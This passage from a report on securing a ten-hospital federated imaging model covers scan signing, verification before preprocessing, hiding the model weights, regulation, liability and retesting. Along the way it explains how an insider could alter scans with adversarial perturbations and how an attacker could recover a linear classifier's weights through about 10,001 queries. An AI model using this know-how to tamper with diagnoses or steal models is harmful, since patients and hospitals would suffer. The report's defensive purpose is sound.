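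The current edition, DICOM (2026), leaves several decisions to the hospitals. It permits older hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. A federation should require SHA-256 or stronger. The basic profile also doesn't specify which parts of the file to sign. If a signature leaves out the patient's identity, somebody could attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient without invalidating the signature. Each site also sets its own policy on certificates, which link a public key to its owner, so the hospitals in a federation have to agree whose certificates they trust.

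A signature can't reveal changes made before signing. Suppose Hospital A signs scans on the computer that sends out referrals, not on the scanner. If an employee alters a scan in the archive on Monday and the computer signs it on Tuesday, Hospital B's check succeeds because the file hasn't changed since it was signed. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) notes that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity. An image taken with a patch on the camera lens would also pass, as would a scan signed with a stolen key.

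The scanner should therefore sign each scan before the file leaves the machine. DICOM also supports independent timestamps, which give some protection if the signing key is stolen, because a scan taken on Monday but signed on Wednesday would be suspicious. Approval by a technician or doctor can't replace the scanner's signature, because DICOM records approval in a separate signature with no direct link to the scanner's, and the person approving the scan may be looking at an altered one.

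### Checks between the scanner and the model

The FDA recommends that device manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Encrypted transfer, usually with the TLS protocol that also protects websites, stops such an attacker from changing a scan unnoticed between two computers. The protection ends when the receiving computer decrypts the file, so it doesn't stop an employee at Hospital A or an intruder in Hospital B's archive from altering the scan. Ordinary checksums are even weaker because they catch accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the scan and calculate a new checksum without a secret key.

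Hospital B should verify the signature as late as possible, just before preprocessing. Cropping and rescaling change the pixels, so the signature no longer matches the array that enters the model. To check the preprocessing, the hospital can repeat it on a second computer, starting from the verified file, and compare the two arrays, which should match apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger difference would expose an intruder who alters only the model's copy of a scan, unless the intruder controls both computers.

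If the scanners can't sign images, Hospital B can request the original from Hospital A's archive through a separate channel and subtract one image from the other. Both files must be lossless. If compression has changed some pixels of an 8-bit image by four grey levels, the changes made by an attack at the smaller budget of 0.01 could be indistinguishable from the compression errors. The comparison also fails if the attacker has altered the archive.

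A log that Hospital A cannot rewrite would help with that. A computer beside the scanner could send the log a hash of each scan as soon as it is taken. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so ten hospitals that each make 200 scans a day would add only about 23 megabytes a year. The obstacle is connecting every scanner to the log.

### Who can read the weights

Over fifty rounds of training, ten hospitals receive a total of 500 copies of the shared weights. If they keep them all, an attacker could look for any of 500 files. If each hospital deletes its old copy when the next version arrives, only ten remain across the hospitals. The hub needs to delete its old checkpoints too. Hospitals can also restrict access to the file to a few named people and log each time someone reads it.

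FDA asks manufacturers to keep confidential any data whose disclosure could lead to patient harm, and the weights of a shared model fit that description. It also recommends designing systems so that an attacker who fully compromises one device cannot obtain the encryption keys for others. FedAvg creates a similar problem with weights, since an attacker who steals one copy can prepare attacks on all ten hospitals.

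An administrator who can read everything on a computer can get around access rules, but normally cannot read the memory of a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. The chip first sends the federation's key server a signed hash of the program it has loaded. If the hash matches that of the approved training program, the server releases the key that decrypts the model's weights, and training takes place inside the protected area. The update must also be encrypted before it leaves, because a hospital that could read its locally trained weights would have a close copy of the shared model. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, so it makes theft harder but not impossible.

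Encrypted inference keeps the weights away from the hospital altogether. The hospital encrypts a scan and sends it to a server, which runs the model without decrypting the scan and returns an encrypted output. For the linear classifier, Paillier encryption is enough. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the power w gives the encryption of w times that number. With pixel values and weights converted to whole numbers, the server calculates

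$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} E(x_i)^{w_i} = E\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i\Big)$$

where E is encryption. For two pixels with values 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 1, the result is the encryption of 11. The server never sees the pixels and the hospital never sees the weights. Deep networks need more elaborate schemes, which are far slower.

The hospital still sees the outputs and can use them to work out the weights. For a linear classifier, a black image scores b, the constant term, and an image in which only pixel i has the value 1 scores w_i + b. With 10,000 pixels, 10,001 such queries recover the entire classifier. For a deep network, the same number of queries gives only an estimate of the gradient for one scan, though better methods need fewer queries. A limit of 200 scans a day would make 10,001 queries take just over 50 days, and returning a label instead of a score would reveal less per query.

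### After a hospital leaves

A former member may keep its copy of the model, so the remaining hospitals may want to replace theirs. Retraining from scratch may protect them less than they expect, because the former member would still be roughly in the position of Kim and colleagues' outside attacker. That attacker built attacks on a separately trained FedAvg model, and they worked almost as well as attacks built on the exact weights on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less well on CelebA. The hospitals should therefore test the new model against attacks built with the old copy before relying on it. Continuing to train the old weights takes less computation but probably protects even less, because the new model stays closer to the former member's copy.

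| Measure | Attacker it stops | Attacker who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the scanner | Anyone who alters the file afterwards, including staff at the sending hospital | Someone who controls the scanner or its key |
| Encrypted transfer | An outsider on the network | Anyone with access at either end |
| Check just before the model reads the scan | An intruder who alters the model's copy | An intruder who controls the checking software |
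| Comparison with the original | A sender who alters only the outgoing copy | Someone who can alter the archive |
| Access limits on the weights | Most staff at a member hospital | The few with access, and administrators |
| Protected hardware or encrypted inference | Staff who would copy the weights | Someone with a substitute model or enough queries |
| New model after a hospital leaves | A former member, if its old attacks no longer transfer | A former member who trains a better substitute |

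### Secrecy against training and audit

A hospital's computers need the weights to train the model, but its staff need them only for some tasks. An auditor needs them to calculate gradients for PGD, and may also want to check whether the model has memorised patient data. An investigator looking into a missed tumour has to rerun the version that was in use at the time, which is impossible if the federation has deleted it.

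One compromise is to keep a single encrypted copy of every version that has been in clinical use and to require two hospitals' approval to open it. Auditors could run attacks inside protected hardware and receive the results but not the weights. The hospitals would have to agree on the auditing program beforehand, because a program that returned full gradients would reveal much of what the hardware is meant to hide. Someone should also check the training program, because a hospital that can't see what runs on its computer has to trust that the program doesn't leak patient data.

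If their budget is limited, the ten hospitals should protect the scans first. Hiding the weights weakens an attack but doesn't prevent it. A signature blocks an altered file no matter how much the attacker knows about the model, provided Hospital B checks it. Testers should still assume that the attacker has the exact weights, so that the results still hold if the weights leak.

### How well hospitals protect imaging systems

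Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which nobody can verify without those data.

For healthcare as a whole, the same article reports at least 289 security incidents at EU providers in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. Ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted care. In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in healthcare in 2025. These figures show that intruders often get into hospital systems, where some could presumably alter files, but they aren't evidence that anyone has altered a scan. They also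 don't include how many hospitals had good protection.

In 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM published a white paper of cybersecurity guidelines, which Chen and three co-authors presented at SIIM's 2026 meeting. The white paper replaces a 2019 practice parameter, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. The guidelines call for physical, technical and administrative safeguards, with continuous monitoring and regular staff training. One of the presenters, Reza Forghani, warned against loading outside discs and USB drives straight into hospital systems. The import desk is also a sensible place to verify a referred scan's signature.

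The white paper also suggests that outside cloud and AI services can become a single point of failure if nobody actively manages them, as Hardner reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (2026). A federation hub that stores every version of a shared model is one such service.

### What regulators ask for

None of the four main official texts sets out a test for a member hospital that attacks another member's scans.

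| Text | Status | Evasion | Federated models or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final, 3 February 2026; not binding | Covered only by general security testing | Absent from its advice on threat models, testing and controls |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Named as a risk | Not among its seven AI risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Named as a risk | No separate rule |
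| NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2 | March 2025; voluntary | Covered in detail | Covers malicious clients in training |

FDA's cybersecurity guidance is useful to testers, although its advice on threat models and testing does not mention AI. FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, and instead asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This approach suits adversarial perturbations, since their frequency is unknown. FDA also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", which describes how a device withstands attacks that could harm many patients at once. Its example is a ward of bedside monitors that all restart together, but a model shared by ten hospitals deserves the same analysis.

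FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more relevant to the subject. Manufacturers should address data poisoning, model inversion or theft, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift, according to the summary of the guidance in Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, marked as not for implementation. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publication plan.

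Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. A hospital's permission to hold the federation's model probably doesn't include permission to manipulate another hospital's results, though a lawyer could argue about whether the hospital counts as a third party.

Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

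Article 15 may also never apply to imaging models in full. The amendment lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where device law gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. A federation planning now should record which version of the rules it used.

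The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) discusses federated learning, but under poisoning attacks. Its terms for an attacker's knowledge are useful for describing an insider, but it sets no pass mark and requires no test.

### What the test file should hold

The test file should let someone who wasn't there repeat the test and understand what the hospitals decided. Beyond the threat model and the results in the earlier reporting checklist, it needs:

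- a hash of the tested weights, with the versions of the import and preprocessing software;
- a register of every person and organisation that has received a copy of the model, and which version;
- any public network that the model started from;
- the points at which software signs and verifies scans, and what happens to a scan that fails;
- the testers' names, expertise and independence from the developers;
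- each weakness found, the decision to fix or accept it, and who made that decision;
- the events that will trigger a new test.

Several of these items match what FDA expects in a penetration test report, which should state the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the test, and its findings. FDA also asks for any outside tester's original report and the reasons for leaving any weakness unfixed. It requires manufacturers of internet-capable devices to list the devices' software components, and a federation could include the public starting network in that list. For the threat model, Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025, which covers medical devices that use machine learning.

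The record of testing also needs protection because it may contain working perturbations, including a universal pattern that an attacker could reuse. Every member of the federation should see the results, but only the testers need the altered scans. These scans should be made from public data, clearly labelled as tests and kept out of the clinical archive. Signing and timestamping the record when the test ends makes it harder for anyone to make the results look better after an incident.

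### Who answers for a fault

Suppose an employee at Hospital A alters a glioma scan. Hospital B's model, which all ten hospitals helped to train, labels it "no tumour", and the radiologist there agrees. The employee is plainly at fault. Hospital A may also have failed to control access to its scans, the coordinator may have skipped a test, and Hospital B may have imported the file without checking its signature.

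The FDA says manufacturers, hospitals, other healthcare providers and patients share responsibility for device security, but the legal duties to monitor weaknesses and supply updates fall on the manufacturer. The manufacturer is easy to identify when a company sells the finished model, but ten hospitals that build a model for themselves may have to decide which of them takes that role.

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", which develops a system or puts its name on it, and fewer on the "deployer" that uses it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, so each hospital that personalises its copy by retraining it locally or adding private layers might take on a provider's legal responsibility. The 2026 amendment adds fines for neglecting the Act's duties to share information and make written agreements along the supply chain.

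The hospitals' agreement should set out who is responsible for what, so that a court doesn't have to decide. It can name one organisation to maintain the register of copies, one to commission tests and one with the power to withdraw the model from every site. Each hospital would remain responsible for its own scanners, keys and import checks. The agreement should also require a departing member to delete its copies and state which versions it held, although nobody can prove that a deletion was complete.

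### When to test again

Testing after each of 50 training rounds would be excessive. The hospitals need results for every version they intend to use on patients, and for some changes that leave the weights alone:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new round of training produces weights for clinical use | The minimum set of attacks, and accuracy on unaltered scans |
| A hospital joins | The newcomer as attacker and as victim |
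| A hospital leaves | Attacks from its last copy against the current model and each later version |
| The import or preprocessing software changes | Old altered files, and new attacks designed for the new software |
| The model gets a new use, such as triage | The errors that matter for that use |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack, or staff suspect an incident | The attack in question, adapted to any defence in use |
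| A year passes without any of these | The minimum set again |

FDA gives yearly testing as an example of an interval a manufacturer might choose based on risk. Monitoring can also prompt new tests. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes Assess-AI, an ACR registry for tracking imaging models after installation. A drop in a model's performance in the registry would justify a new test, but an attack on one patient would be far too small to show up.

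Adding an eleventh hospital raises the number of attacker-victim pairs from 90 to 110. If the new hospital only receives the finished models, testers can test only the 20 new pairs. If it joins in further training, every hospital's weights change and all 110 pairs need testing. After a hospital leaves, testers can stop using its old copy of the model once attacks built with that copy work no better than attacks built with an outsider's substitute model.

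Regulators may not ask for a new test after retraining. FDA lists changes to an algorithm that leave the software's structure and connections the same as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and asks for less documentation in such cases. New weights seem to fit that description, yet they can change which perturbations work and how often. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer seek approval for planned changes in advance. A federation could close the gap by writing the robustness test into its change control plan, with a limit on missed tumours that every new version must meet before any hospital installs it.
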